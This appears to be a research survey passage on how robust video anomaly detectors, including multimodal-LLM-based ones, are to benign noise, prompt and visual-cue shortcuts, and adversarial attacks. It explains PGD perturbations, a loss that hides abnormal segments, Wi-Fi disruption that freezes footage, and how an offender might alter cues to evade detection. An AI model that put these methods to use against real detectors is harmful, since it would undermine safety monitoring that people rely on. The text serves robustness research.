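Detectors seem to withstand independent pixel noise more easily than attacks. *FTDMamba* (2026) describes a drone-footage detector, also without a language model, that still had an AUROC of 63.9% on one dataset after its developers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 250 brightness levels. That standard deviation is 500 times the half-level budget in the attacks of Nafez and colleagues, which pushed other older detectors far below chance. The comparison is only illustrative because the detectors and footage differ, but it fits the linear example well.

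### Do multimodal detectors cope better?

Nafez and colleagues think MLLM-based detectors resist benign noise better than older ones. In an appendix to the FrameShield paper, they credit Holmes-VAU and LAVAD with "enhanced semantic understanding and resilience to benign noise". This is plausible, because a detector that reasons about "a man hitting another man" should be less affected by image grain than one that relies on low-level visual patterns.

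But the appendix contains no noise test. Its comparison table reports AUROC only for clean video and video under PGD, not for blur, fog, low light or compression. Holmes-VAU and LAVAD did score somewhat higher under PGD than the older detectors, though still no higher than 21.4%. This result can't replace a noise test. It also isn't quite a fair comparison, because the attack on Holmes-VAU and LAVAD targeted their generated text, whereas the attack on the older detectors directly targeted their anomaly scores.

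No one seems to have published a corruption test of an MLLM-based video anomaly detector. In the closest study, *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) had small multimodal models inspect 410 photographs of industrial products for defects. They then repeated the questions after adding motion blur to half of the images and darkening the other half. They list degraded images among the conditions in which the models' answers no longer reflect what is in the picture.

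A change in the operator's wording is as ordinary as blur and could also cause errors. In one example, a model found exposed copper wires in a cable when asked neutrally about defects, but described the cable as intact when asked to confirm that there were no major defects.

*VID-AD* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. It covers logical anomalies in still images, where objects may look normal individually but break a rule about how they belong together. The paper's method reasons about language descriptions, and its score varied by only 0.037 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the best and worst of five conditions, which included blur and low light. Several purely visual methods varied much more. This supports the idea of Nafez and colleagues, at least for anomalies that remain recognizable in a blurry image, such as a missing object. Blur may still hide a thief's hand in a shop.

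The best evidence for video comes from tests of question-answering models. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on everyday videos and footage of road accidents. It added twelve kinds of corruption to the videos, including rain, fog, defocus and low bitrate, and kept the multiple-choice questions the same. Every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy. InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters, a later relative of the model used in VERA, lost 10.7 points.

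Losses of this size don't suggest that multimodal models are robust to noise. They can't be compared directly with the roughly 13 points that XDVioDet lost on average to visual faults, because the tasks, metrics and severities differ. A direct comparison would require running both kinds of detector on the same corrupted surveillance videos.

Tests with artificial noise may not even rank models correctly. He and colleagues also tested models on real footage of driving at night and in rain, snow and fog. Of two models with about 8 billion parameters each, MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions but lost to it under all four real ones. This is a reason to treat the corruptions in RobustA with some caution as well. Still, training Qwen3.5-9B on the artificially corrupted videos raised its accuracy on the real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%.

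### Small and compressed models

Running the detector near the camera will probably require a small or compressed model. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit weights, with SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters and 16-bit weights. Erol applied a mild Gaussian blur to 100 still images that both models had handled correctly.

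With blur, both models' scores dropped from 100% to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test is too small to show that blur lowered either score, let alone whether one model is more sensitive than the other.

Erol then tried the 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. It scored 97% both before and after blurring, which he takes as a sign that compression makes the model somewhat more sensitive to blur. The evidence is thin, because he had chosen images that the compressed model got right, so its score could only fall, while the 16-bit model's score could also rise. Both versions scored 97% on the blurred images.

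The images were probably also too easy. Erol notes that selecting pictures both models got right may favour simple scenes. For images from a captioning dataset, a caption counted as correct if it shared even one content word with the reference. A blurred fight described as "two men dancing" could pass because of the word "men".

Model size does not reliably predict robustness either. In He and colleagues' tests, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost 7.9 points and the 2-billion version lost 11.3, but a newer Qwen model with 125 billion parameters lost 9.0. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a large set of corruption tests on VLMs, also concludes that robustness does not simply follow from parameter count.

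### When answers are stable because detail gets lost

Noise that destroys fine visual detail can also leave a model's answers unchanged because the model fails to use that detail in its answers. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) found some evidence of this by measuring the effect of noise at several points inside VLMs.

The task was to name the main object in photographs from a standard dataset, Pascal VOC. The researchers corrupted the photographs with four types of random noise, two types of blur and artificial snow, all chosen for being relatively hard for VLMs. To measure how much information the vision encoder and the connector preserved, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the object from the model's internal features. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table gives accuracy before and after corruption.

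| Model | Probe on vision encoder | Probe on connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 38.0% → 38.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% |

In all four models, noise reduced the accuracy of the written answers less than that of the probes. The models with the worst answers were also the most stable. BLIP-2 lost no accuracy, but most of its answers were already wrong without noise. LLaVA-NEXT, which gave the best answers on clean images, lost 6.8 points. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the answers only appear robust, because visual information transfers poorly to them even without noise.

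Their tests on clean images show how much visual information can be lost between the encoder and the written answer. On dog breeds and bird species, a probe on LLaVA-NEXT's vision encoder was right 90.2% of the time, but the written answers were right only 24.5% of the time. A surveillance model with this weakness might describe a shoplifter as "a man standing by a shelf" in both clear and blurred video, so its answer would be stable but miss the theft both times.

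This matters for LAVAD in particular because it uses BLIP-2 to generate captions. However, the comparison puts BLIP-2 at a slight disadvantage because it had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had trouble with the multiple-choice question rather than the image. LAVAD uses it only for captioning, which it was built to do.

The detail also seems to pass through the connector into the language model. Chandhok and colleagues trained a probe on the output features of InstructBLIP's language model, and the probe's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.5% under noise, while the written answers hardly changed. So the language model had information about the object, and noise damaged it, but the written answers reflected little of this.

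Lost detail explains BLIP-2's results well, but it fits newer video models less well. If it were the main reason for stability, the weakest models should lose the least to noise, but in GRAPE-Bench the pattern was closer to the reverse. Qwen3.6, one of the two most accurate models on corrupted video, had the smallest loss (7.8 points), and VideoLLaMA3, one of the weaker ones, had the largest (11.4). Lost detail is therefore a poor explanation for Qwen3.6's results, and at least some of the better models' stability seems to be real.

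Neither explanation gives much reason to expect robustness against an attacker. Even if a model ignores most of the detail in a frame, its answer has to depend on some of the pixels, and an attacker can use the gradient to find them.

### What a proper noise test would need

The usual ways of measuring a detector can make it look more stable than it is. Decoded answers can hide the effects of both noise and attacks because they are coarse. In Song and Lee's tests, they took an average of only 7 distinct values over all of UCF-Crime.

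Overall AUROC hardly tests whether a detector finds the right moment within a video, because only about 0.4% of the pairs of abnormal and normal frames in UCF-Crime come from the same video. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) replaced each frame's score with the average for its video, which removes all information about when the event happened. LAVAD's AUROC fell only from 80.28% to 79.66%, and on XD-Violence, VERA's rose from 85.50% to 87.39%. A noise test that reported only overall AUROC could therefore show almost no change in a detector that could no longer identify when the crime took place.

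Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, avoid some of these problems, though they study general questions about video. They test 14 video-language models on the same videos with random noise, motion blur and compression, and with adversarial noise built on substitute models. For each change, they take the questions a model answered correctly on clean video and count how many it still answers correctly, so a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong.

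They found that high accuracy on clean video did not reliably predict stability, and that misleading evidence tended to do more damage than blur or noise. Their misleading evidence included false subtitles as well as adversarial noise, so this result alone doesn't show that adversarial noise is worse than ordinary noise. The same design would test the claim of Nafez and colleagues directly if it were applied to VERA or Holmes-VAU on surveillance footage, with separate results for each change and scores taken from the models' probabilities.

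## The visual and semantic cues the detectors depend on

When a detector flags a man who slips a bottle into his jacket and walks out of a shop, several cues could have raised the anomaly score. The bottle, the movement of his hand and the shelves behind him are visual cues. The clip may also resemble the many examples of theft the model saw in training, and that resemblance is a semantic cue. If the operator's prompt contains the word "shoplifting" or a definition of it, those words are also a cue.

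An attacker who knows which cue a detector depends on might change that cue without changing the crime. Researchers have learned a fair amount about which cues matter, mostly by testing detectors in new places and with new prompts. They have done much less to test whether an attacker could exploit these cues.

### A fight in a boxing ring

In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare pictures of two fights at a boxing match, one in the ring, where fighting is normal, and one in the audience. They argue that detectors with a general notion of normality tend to flag both, because they respond to the category "fight" and ignore where it happens. The paper gives no detector scores for these pictures, so they only illustrate the argument.

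Their experiment uses StreetScene, a dataset filmed on a single street, with anomalies such as jaywalking and illegal parking. A parked car can be normal in one spot and abnormal a little further along, so detecting illegal parking requires information about that street. The researchers ran four general detectors on StreetScene and compared each one's results with the AUROC its developers had published for UCF-Crime. The last two detectors in the table learned what is normal from footage of the scene.

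| Detector | UCF-Crime | StreetScene |
|---|---|---|
| LAVAD | 80% | 56% |
| EventVAD | 82% | 53% |
| VADTree | 85% | 49% |
| VERA | 86% | 0% (50% with ties counted half) |
| Contextual GMM | – | 67% |
| MLLM-EVAD | – | 67% |

VERA's 0% AUROC on StreetScene is misleading. VERA classified every frame as normal, so all frames tie and the AUROC should be 50%, the same as chance. Mumcu and colleagues instead count VERA as detecting nothing until its false positive rate reaches 100%, which gives an area of zero under the curve. A true 0% would mean that VERA ranked every abnormal frame below every normal one, in which case reversing its scores would give a perfect detector.

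VERA's training data for this test included all the abnormal videos in the test set, so unfamiliar events don't explain this failure. Mumcu and colleagues attribute it to an inability to reason about where things happen. Small figures in a wide street view may also have contributed.

StreetScene differs from UCF-Crime in its camera, setting and kinds of event, so the drop can't be attributed to any one cue. The four researchers also have a stake in the comparison, since they built MLLM-EVAD and one of them, Jones, helped create StreetScene. Still, MLLM-EVAD also uses an MLLM to describe what people are doing, so its lead over LAVAD suggests that the general detectors do worse because they lack information about the street, not because they use language models.

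### Adding class names to the prompt

An operator can supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. Yao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google. They cut footage from ShanghaiTech and CHAD, another surveillance dataset, into clips of one, two or three seconds and asked the model to answer 1 for abnormal or 0 for normal. They tested 13 wordings of the prompt, each with and without a list of the dataset's anomaly classes.

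Without the list, the model missed most of the abnormal clips in ShanghaiTech. Its recall, the share of abnormal clips it flagged, ranged from 0.7% to 17.8% depending on the prompt and clip length. Its precision was always at least 82%, so most of the clips it flagged were abnormal.

Yao and colleagues combine precision (P) and recall (R) into the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Their headline result is that class names raised the peak F1 on ShanghaiTech from 0.09 to 0.64. Both figures come from one prompt with three-second clips, which showed the largest gain of all. Its recall rose from 4.5% to 53.3%, while its precision fell from 100% to 81.2%. The best prompt without class names had already reached 0.29, so the best F1 rose by 0.35. On CHAD, the best F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.48, though one prompt did slightly worse with class names for three-second clips.

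Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise the events but lacks knowledge of what to look for. That is plausible, but adding the class names also changes the task. ShanghaiTech's annotators counted bicycles and running as anomalies, and a prompt asking for "unsafe" or "unexpected" behaviour doesn't convey that. A model that labels a campus cyclist normal may still have detected the cyclist. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the model a definition of "anomaly" that the original prompt left out.

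Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the strongest models of late 2026, but small open models show the same bias towards "normal". *FineVAU* (2026), a benchmark, tested five of them on describing surveillance events and found that they invented normal events in abnormal footage more often than the reverse. Kim and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly about videos from UBnormal, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, and it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 20%.

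### Six good questions and forty-two

Naming concrete things to look for can help a detector, as class names do. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*, compared three questions about the same UCF-Crime videos: whether there was "any anomaly event", whether the video showed a named class such as arson, and whether it showed something concrete, such as fire or smoke. The vague first question did worst in nearly every crime category.

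They then had a model write concrete questions for each class, group the overlapping ones, and condense the groups into six. One asks whether people are "confronting, attacking, or restraining each other", and another asks whether vehicles are colliding or losing control. With these questions, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 74.50% to 89.83%. Two other open models gained 11 and 12 points.

More questions did not help. The table shows the results of varying the number of questions and of drawing them at random from the original pool of 42.

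| Questions in the prompt | AUROC, condensed questions | Abnormal videos flagged | AUROC, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.71% | 61.43% | 70.10% |
| 6 | 89.83% | 85.00% | 80.83% |
| 9 | 87.67% | 80.00% | 81.24% |
| 12 | 83.36% | 70.71% | 77.88% |
| All 42 | – | – | 67.17% |

The model did worse with the full pool than with the vague question, even though the pool covered every class. Zou and colleagues suspect that long prompts make the model hallucinate. Whatever the cause, the verdicts on many videos changed while the frames and the model stayed the same, which is clear evidence that the model relies on cues in the prompt.

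The paper lists an AUROC of 89.83% beside the frame-level results of LAVAD and VERA, but its detector seems to have done an easier task, giving one yes-or-no answer for each video without locating the event. When a detector gives only yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of abnormal cases it flags and the share of normal cases it passes. UCF-Crime's test set has 140 abnormal and 150 normal videos. Flagging 119 of the abnormal videos (85%) and passing 142 of the normal ones gives exactly 89.83%, and the other rows for condensed questions fit the same pattern. By the same arithmetic, the detector passed between 142 and 144 normal videos in all of those rows, so nearly all of the difference between prompts comes from how many abnormal videos it flagged.

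The questions partly transfer to other datasets and crime classes. With questions written for XD-Violence, the model scored 81.86% on UCF-Crime. When Zou and colleagues wrote questions from only seven of the crime classes, the model detected 61.03% of the videos from the remaining classes, compared with 31.16% for the vague question. It detected one shooting, citing confrontation and restraint, although no question mentioned shooting, so it evidently does more than match the name of a crime.

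### When the definition makes no difference

A detector can also ignore the operator's definition of an anomaly. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) calls this definition blindness. If a video contains a shooting and later an explosion, a detector that follows definitions should score the shooting highest when asked for shootings and the explosion highest when asked for explosions, but a definition-blind detector produces the same score curve for both requests.

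The usual tests can miss this. They count frames of the requested event as positives and everything else as negatives, including other anomalies. AUROC then splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = ω · AUROC(target against normal) + (1 − ω) · AUROC(target against other anomalies)

Here ω is the share of normal frames among the negatives. Under one standard protocol, ω is 96.4% on UCF-Crime and 87.9% on XD-Violence, so the second part has little effect on the score. LaGoVAD, a detector built to accept user definitions, scored 85.9% on XD-Violence under this protocol. It separated the requested events from normal frames with an AUROC of 90.3%, but from other anomalies with an AUROC of only 55.4%.

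Song and Lee also tested an internal branch of LaGoVAD that never receives the user's definition of an anomaly. It reached 84.7%, 1.2 points below the full model, so LaGoVAD gets nearly all of its result from visual signs that something is wrong, regardless of what the user asked it to detect.

General-purpose models follow definitions better, though not reliably. In the table of XD-Violence results, the first column gives AUROC for ranking the requested event above other anomalies. The next two columns give the number of points a model gains at picking out one event in a video with two or more when the prompt names that event instead of another.

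| Model | Requested event against other anomalies | Gain in two-event clips made for the test | Gain in 43 natural videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 41.0% | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| VadCLIP | 60.8% | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.1% | 36.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 34.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.5% | 27.1 | −6.1 |

InternVL3 and the Qwen models gained about 30 points on the artificial clips and nothing on the natural ones, possibly because the artificial clips join events from different videos, so the background changes along with the event. A model could then find the explosion partly by recognizing a background that looks like a place where explosions happen. Events in a natural video often share a setting, so the background is less useful for telling them apart. But 43 videos is a small sample, and Song and Lee did not test this explanation.

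The failure can be avoided. Song and Lee's own scorer subtracts the evidence that all definitions share, so a frame that looks generally violent can't score highly for every request. It gained 36.1 points on the natural videos.

### Objects, scenes and motion

A small detail sometimes decides whether an event is abnormal. *CUEBENCH* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,950 YouTube videos of 32 kinds of event. Eighteen kinds, such as vandalism, are always abnormal, and the other 14 depend on the circumstances. Climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear and abnormal without it. Crossing a road is normal at a zebra crossing on a green light, but not when a pedestrian jaywalks. In the main task, a model has to name the event, the scene and the relevant attribute, such as the gear or the light, and judge whether the combination is abnormal.

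Of the ten existing models Yu and colleagues tested on this task, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest at matching the right kind of event, at 3.37%. A 3-billion-parameter model they trained on CUEBENCH reached 13.63%. The printed formula understates performance because it divides by the number of answers times the number of correct combinations, so a perfect response to a video with two combinations would score only 50%. The models are now old. The results also pool the 14 conditional events with the 18 others, so they don't show how often a model missed the safety gear.

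Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both recognized scenes better than events or attributes. Gemini scored 59.90% for scenes, 38.44% for events and 19.55% for attributes, while Qwen scored 41.41% for scenes, 19.72% for events and 37.72% for attributes. *FineVAU* likewise found that its five models were much better at reporting where a video takes place than at describing fine spatial and temporal detail. A detector that recognizes the scene most easily may rely on it too much when the anomaly is a small action.

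Objects can also mislead a detector. In *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined which objects and phrases often occur together in the training data of vision-language models. They found that the models rely on these pairings and make mistakes when a familiar object appears in a setting that doesn't match them. A knife might therefore raise the anomaly score even in a kitchen. Training a model on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning improved detection, particularly where the scene matters. This study is the closest thing to direct evidence that multimodal detectors take visual shortcuts.

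The detector *Cerberus* (2025) highlights the moving parts of the frame for the model because its developers observed that anomalies come mostly from moving people and objects, while static regions contribute little. This is better suited to detecting a fight than an illegally parked car, which is abnormal because it stays where it is.

Kim and colleagues' detector gives some idea of how much each kind of information helps. One branch receives the frames with a description of the scene, another receives coloured boxes around tracked objects, and a third receives a text summary of events in order. Asked directly, the underlying model detected 3 of 13 burglaries. It detected 4 with the scene description, 7 with the boxes and 8 with the summary. For shoplifting, the boxes raised the count from 4 of 21 to 5, but the scene description lowered it to 2. Perhaps describing what people normally do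 in a shop made theft look like shopping, although a difference of two videos could easily be chance.

In another case, a sudden increase in brightness in a car park at night led the model to report an anomaly when asked directly, but the branch with the scene description correctly classified the video as normal. These comparisons show which extra information improves the verdict, but not which cues the model was using before, because Kim and colleagues never removed any cues.

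### Answering without watching

Video-language models can often answer questions about a video without seeing it. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. On VideoMME, where random guessing gets 25%, GPT-5 answered 48.2% correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. On the other two benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1% and 63.4%.

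Some of these answers are lucky guesses. If a model can work out a share k of the VideoMME answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 58.2% then means k is about 44%, which is still a large share.

The researchers describe four shortcuts. The wording of a question may reveal the answer, as when it asks how a cookie changes after somebody decorates it. General knowledge may be enough, since people who descend cliffs usually use a rope. A model can also eliminate implausible options, such as pouring the cooking oil onto the floor, or guess correctly by assuming a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself.

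Anomaly detection leaves little room for language shortcuts. A detector such as VERA uses the same questions for every clip, so without the video it would give every clip the same score and do no better than guessing. Shortcuts may explain why a model is biased towards "normal", but not how it ranks abnormal frames above normal ones. In LAVAD, however, the language model receives a different caption summary for each stretch of video, so an alarming word in a caption could raise the score by association.

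Explanations are more exposed to cues in the wording of the question. If an operator asks why the robber ran away, the question already mentions a robber and an escape. *Exploring What Why and How* (2024) proposes checking for this problem by cutting the abnormal part out of the video and asking the same questions again. If the answers stay the same, the model probably didn't get them from the event. But the remaining footage may still show broken glass or a police car, so an unchanged answer could come from the background rather than the question.

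### From a cue to an attack

It is tempting to go from these findings straight to a security problem. The detector relies on a cue, an attacker can change the cue without changing the event, and so the attacker can fool the detector. To see what this argument needs, let s(e, c) be the anomaly score of event e when it appears with cue c, and let t be the alarm threshold. To hide the event, the attacker needs a different cue c′ such that

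s(e, c) ≥ t > s(e, c′).

Saying that the detector relies on the cue means only that s(e, c) and s(e, c′) differ. An experiment to show this should change the cue and keep everything else fixed. Existing experiments do this mostly for words.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mumcu and colleagues on StreetScene | Camera, place and kinds of event | Detection method |
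| Yao and colleagues | Class names in the prompt | Model, clips and the rest of the prompt |
| Zou and colleagues | Questions in the prompt | Model and videos |
| Song and Lee | The event that the prompt names | Model and frames |
| Check in *Exploring What Why and How* | The abnormal part of the video | Questions and the rest of the video |

None of these results comes from changing one thing in the picture while keeping the event and the prompt the same. The StreetScene result, which people would most naturally cite as a sign of fragility, is a failure in a new scene and not an attack, because nobody altered anything to make VERA miss the jaywalkers. An offender who knew about this weakness could choose an offence that VERA already misses, which is a problem for the operator. But the result doesn't show whether the same person could make VERA miss a fight that it now catches.

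Some cues are easier for an attacker to change than others. The evidence that detectors depend on a cue is strongest for the prompt, which the operator writes and an attacker normally can't edit, although written text in the scene may offer a way around this. An attacker who knows the prompt could also choose a crime that none of its questions covers. Attackers can't change the camera's location either. They can more easily change clothing, bags, speed and lighting, and a thief can leave a shop as calmly as a customer would.

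Some of these changes also alter the event itself. If the climber in CUEBENCH puts on safety gear, the anomaly score should fall because the climb is now normal. A robber who uses neither a weapon nor a threat is no longer committing a robbery. Reliance on a cue is a weakness only when the cue can change while the correct answer stays the same. An attacker has many such cues to change in a theft, since running and acting nervous are not part of the crime, but far fewer in arson, where the detector can look for the fire.

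An attacker who changes a cue may still be detected. If walking instead of running lowers a thief's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm still sounds. Using several cues can make hiding harder but false alarms easier to cause. Kim and colleagues' best rule for yes-or-no verdicts raises an alarm when any of the three branches does, so a thief would have to get past all three, while someone trying to cause a false alarm has to fool only one. The rule increased recall on UCF-Crime from 51% to 69% and lowered precision from 100% to 93%.

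The brightness error in the car park comes closest to showing that an attacker could exploit a detector's reliance on visual cues. The model reported an anomaly when the light changed, although nothing abnormal had happened. Someone with a strong torch might be able to trigger the same false alarm deliberately. But this is a single error with an innocent cause, and Kim and colleagues had no matching clip without the flash to confirm that the light was responsible. There seems to be no comparable case in which changing a single visible cue hid a crime from a multimodal detector.

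Researchers already build controlled tests of this sort for other tasks. *Causal-HalBench* uses counterfactual images to measure how often a model reports an object that isn't there because it usually appears with one that is. *MoHallBench* (2026) shows a video model an object and includes among the possible answers an action that usually goes with that object but doesn't occur in the video. For anomaly detection, a researcher could film the same staged theft twice with the same camera, once with the thief running and once walking, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "abnormal". Filming an innocent customer at both speeds would show whether the detector can still tell the thief from the customer. The training pairs of Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't test this, because they change the meaning while keeping the appearance similar, whereas a thief who wants to hide would make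 the same theft look different.

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to choose which pixels to change, without first identifying the cues the model depends on. Those pixels may not be ones that a person would recognize as a cue.

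## Pixel attacks on anomaly detectors

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz, 2022) describes what seems to be the first published attack on video anomaly detectors, which needed no gradients. The attacker has no access to the detector but can disrupt the Wi-Fi link between the camera and the server. On a home security camera, this made the video slow down, freeze, and then fast-forward to catch up. The researchers reproduced these faults in two public datasets. A disruption of 500 frames, or about 17 seconds, lowered one detector's AUROC from 85.0% to 68.4% on Avenue, a small dataset of campus footage, and from 72.8% to 55.0% on ShanghaiTech.

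That detector predicts each frame from the previous ones and treats a poor prediction as a sign of an anomaly. Fast-forwarded pedestrians cause false alarms because they are hard to predict. A frozen picture is easy to predict, and when Mumcu and colleagues froze one Avenue video during its anomaly, the anomaly didn't affect the detector's score. An MLLM would presumably miss the event too, because it would receive no new frames during the freeze.

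Pixel attacks leave the video looking normal, but they require much more access. In the experiments below, the attacker has the detector's weights and can alter the frames before the detector processes them.

### How PGD works

PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases some quantity L, which the attacker chooses. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the detector on the current version of the video and compute L.
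2. Compute the gradient of L for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises L.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the "projection" in the name.

If x is the original video and xₜ the version after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)), x − ε, x + ε).

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with ε at 0.5 brightness levels and α at 0.1. After five upward steps the value is 100.5, and further upward steps have no effect. But the other pixels are changing too, and after 40 steps the gradient for this pixel may point the other way. The value then moves back down and may end at 99.5. A single large step can't reverse direction like this, because it uses only the gradient at the original video.

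Nafez and colleagues use 1,000 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the whole detector. That is feasible for a recording, but far too slow for a live camera feed unless the attacker can compute the perturbation in advance.

Their usual budget is half a brightness level, but ordinary video files store only whole levels, so rounding would erase nearly all of the perturbation if the attacker saved it at the same resolution. The attacker therefore has to pass the altered numbers directly to the model after the software decodes the video. Someone who controls only the file might change some pixels by whole levels and rely on the detector to average them when it shrinks the frame, but the paper doesn't test this. The results are better evidence of how sensitive the detectors are than of what an intruder could do to a camera.

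To raise normal scores and lower abnormal ones, Nafez and colleagues choose

L = Σ Yᵢ · Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the anomaly score of segment i, and Yᵢ is +1 for normal segments and −1 for abnormal ones. Many detectors compare neighbouring segments, so a change to one segment can also move the score of the next. The sum takes both effects into account.

### Attacking only the highest score

Attacks on image classifiers usually try to increase the training loss. This is awkward for a weakly supervised detector because its loss compares each video's label with a single score. That score is often the highest segment score, M = max(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)), where f(xᵢ) is the score of segment i.

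Let ℓ(M, y) be the loss for a video with label y. If the detector scores each segment separately, the gradient of the loss for segment i is

- ℓ′(M, y) · ∇f(xᵢ) if segment i has the highest score
- 0 otherwise.

A slight change to any other segment leaves the maximum where it was, so the gradient there is zero and PGD doesn't alter those pixels. Nafez and colleagues conclude that the attack reaches only one frame. (In PromptMIL, the detector they attack here, it reaches one segment of 16 frames.)

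This is true of a single step, but over many steps the attack can reach more of the video. Once it has pushed the top segment's score below the second-highest, the second segment becomes the next target. Suppose an abnormal video has four segments and the attacker can move any score by up to 0.8.

| Attack | Normal segments | Abnormal segments | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9 | 100% |
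| Lower the highest score | about 0.1, 0.1 | about 0.1, 0.1 | about 50% |
| Lower every score | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 75% |
| Lower abnormal scores and raise normal ones | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1 | 0% |

The attack on the highest score levels the scores at about 0.1, where the first segment runs out of budget. The ranking is then close to random, but not reversed, because this attack never raises the score of a normal segment.

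Nafez and colleagues trained versions of PromptMIL with four ways of combining segment scores into a video score. They attacked the video score with a budget of 2/255 and compared this attack with a frame-level attack that targets each segment score separately. The table shows within-anomaly AUROC after each attack.

| Target of the attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.4% | 51.2% | 48.6% |
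| Log-sum-exp (a soft maximum) | 43.8% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| SmoothMax (another soft maximum) | 49.7% | 48.7% | 47.1% |
| Attention-weighted score | 43.6% | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Each segment's own score | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

MSAD is a dataset of surveillance footage from many kinds of scene. Without an attack, PromptMIL's within-anomaly AUROC is 55.7% on TAD and 68.5% on MSAD, so attacking the maximum lowers it by about 10 and 20 points, respectively. The frame-level attack reverses the ranking almost completely, even at a quarter of the 2/255 budget, where the AUROC falls to 2.6% on TAD and 3.6% on MSAD.

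The derivation explains the result for the maximum but not for log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp score is log Σ exp f(xᵢ), and its gradient for segment i is wᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ), where wᵢ = exp f(xᵢ) / Σ exp f(xⱼ). These weights are always positive and PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the weights do not affect the step and every segment gets a full one. AUROC nevertheless stays between 39% and 44%.

The direction of the attack is a better explanation. In an abnormal video, the attack on log-sum-exp lowers all the scores, as in the third row of the four-segment example. The frame-level attack uses labels to push the scores of normal and abnormal segments in opposite directions. Nafez and colleagues changed both the reach of the attack and its use of labels, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Testing a frame-level attack that lowers every score would have separated the two effects.

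The video-level attack is also stronger than its AUROC suggests. If the operator's alarm sounds whenever any segment's score exceeds a threshold, an attacker needs to push the highest score below that threshold, which is what this attack tries to do. It could hide a robbery completely and still leave AUROC near 50%. However, it is poor at reversing a ranking, and Nafez and colleagues found when building their defence that it was a poor source of training examples.

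### Older detectors under the frame-level attack

Nafez and colleagues ran the frame-level attack, with a budget of 0.5/255, on seven existing detectors. The table shows AUROC before and after the attack for six of them.

| Detector | UCF-Crime, overall | UCF-Crime, within-anomaly | ShanghaiTech, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 85.7% → 7.3% | 63.9% → 10.2% | 97.2% → 8.5% |
| TEVAD | 84.9% → 0.0% | 60.3% → 2.6% | 98.1% → 8.4% |
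| MGFN | 84.3% → 11.8% | 64.9% → 13.3% | 93.9% → 7.1% |
| UMIL | 86.8% → 4.7% | 68.7% → 6.2% | 96.8% → 2.8% |
| UR-DMU | 86.8% → 6.7% | 68.8% → 7.2% | 96.2% → 11.2% |
| VadCLIP | 88.0% → 8.2% | 69.3% → 8.0% | 97.5% → 3.6% |

Under attack, none of the seven detectors kept an overall AUROC above 12.1% across the paper's five datasets. The figures would be near 50% if the attack had only removed the detectors' ability to tell abnormal frames from normal ones. At 7.3%, RTFM ranks a random abnormal frame below a random normal one about 93% of the time.

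Detectors built on image-text models did no better than the rest. VadCLIP and UMIL both use CLIP, and their results fall within the range of the others. TEVAD is the older detector most similar to LAVAD because it adds captions from a video captioning model to its visual features. It did worst of all on UCF-Crime, which shows that adding captions to a detector doesn't necessarily protect it. This doesn't show that captions are easy to attack, because an attacker can change TEVAD's visual features without changing the captions.

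### Forcing a caption on Holmes-VAU and LAVAD

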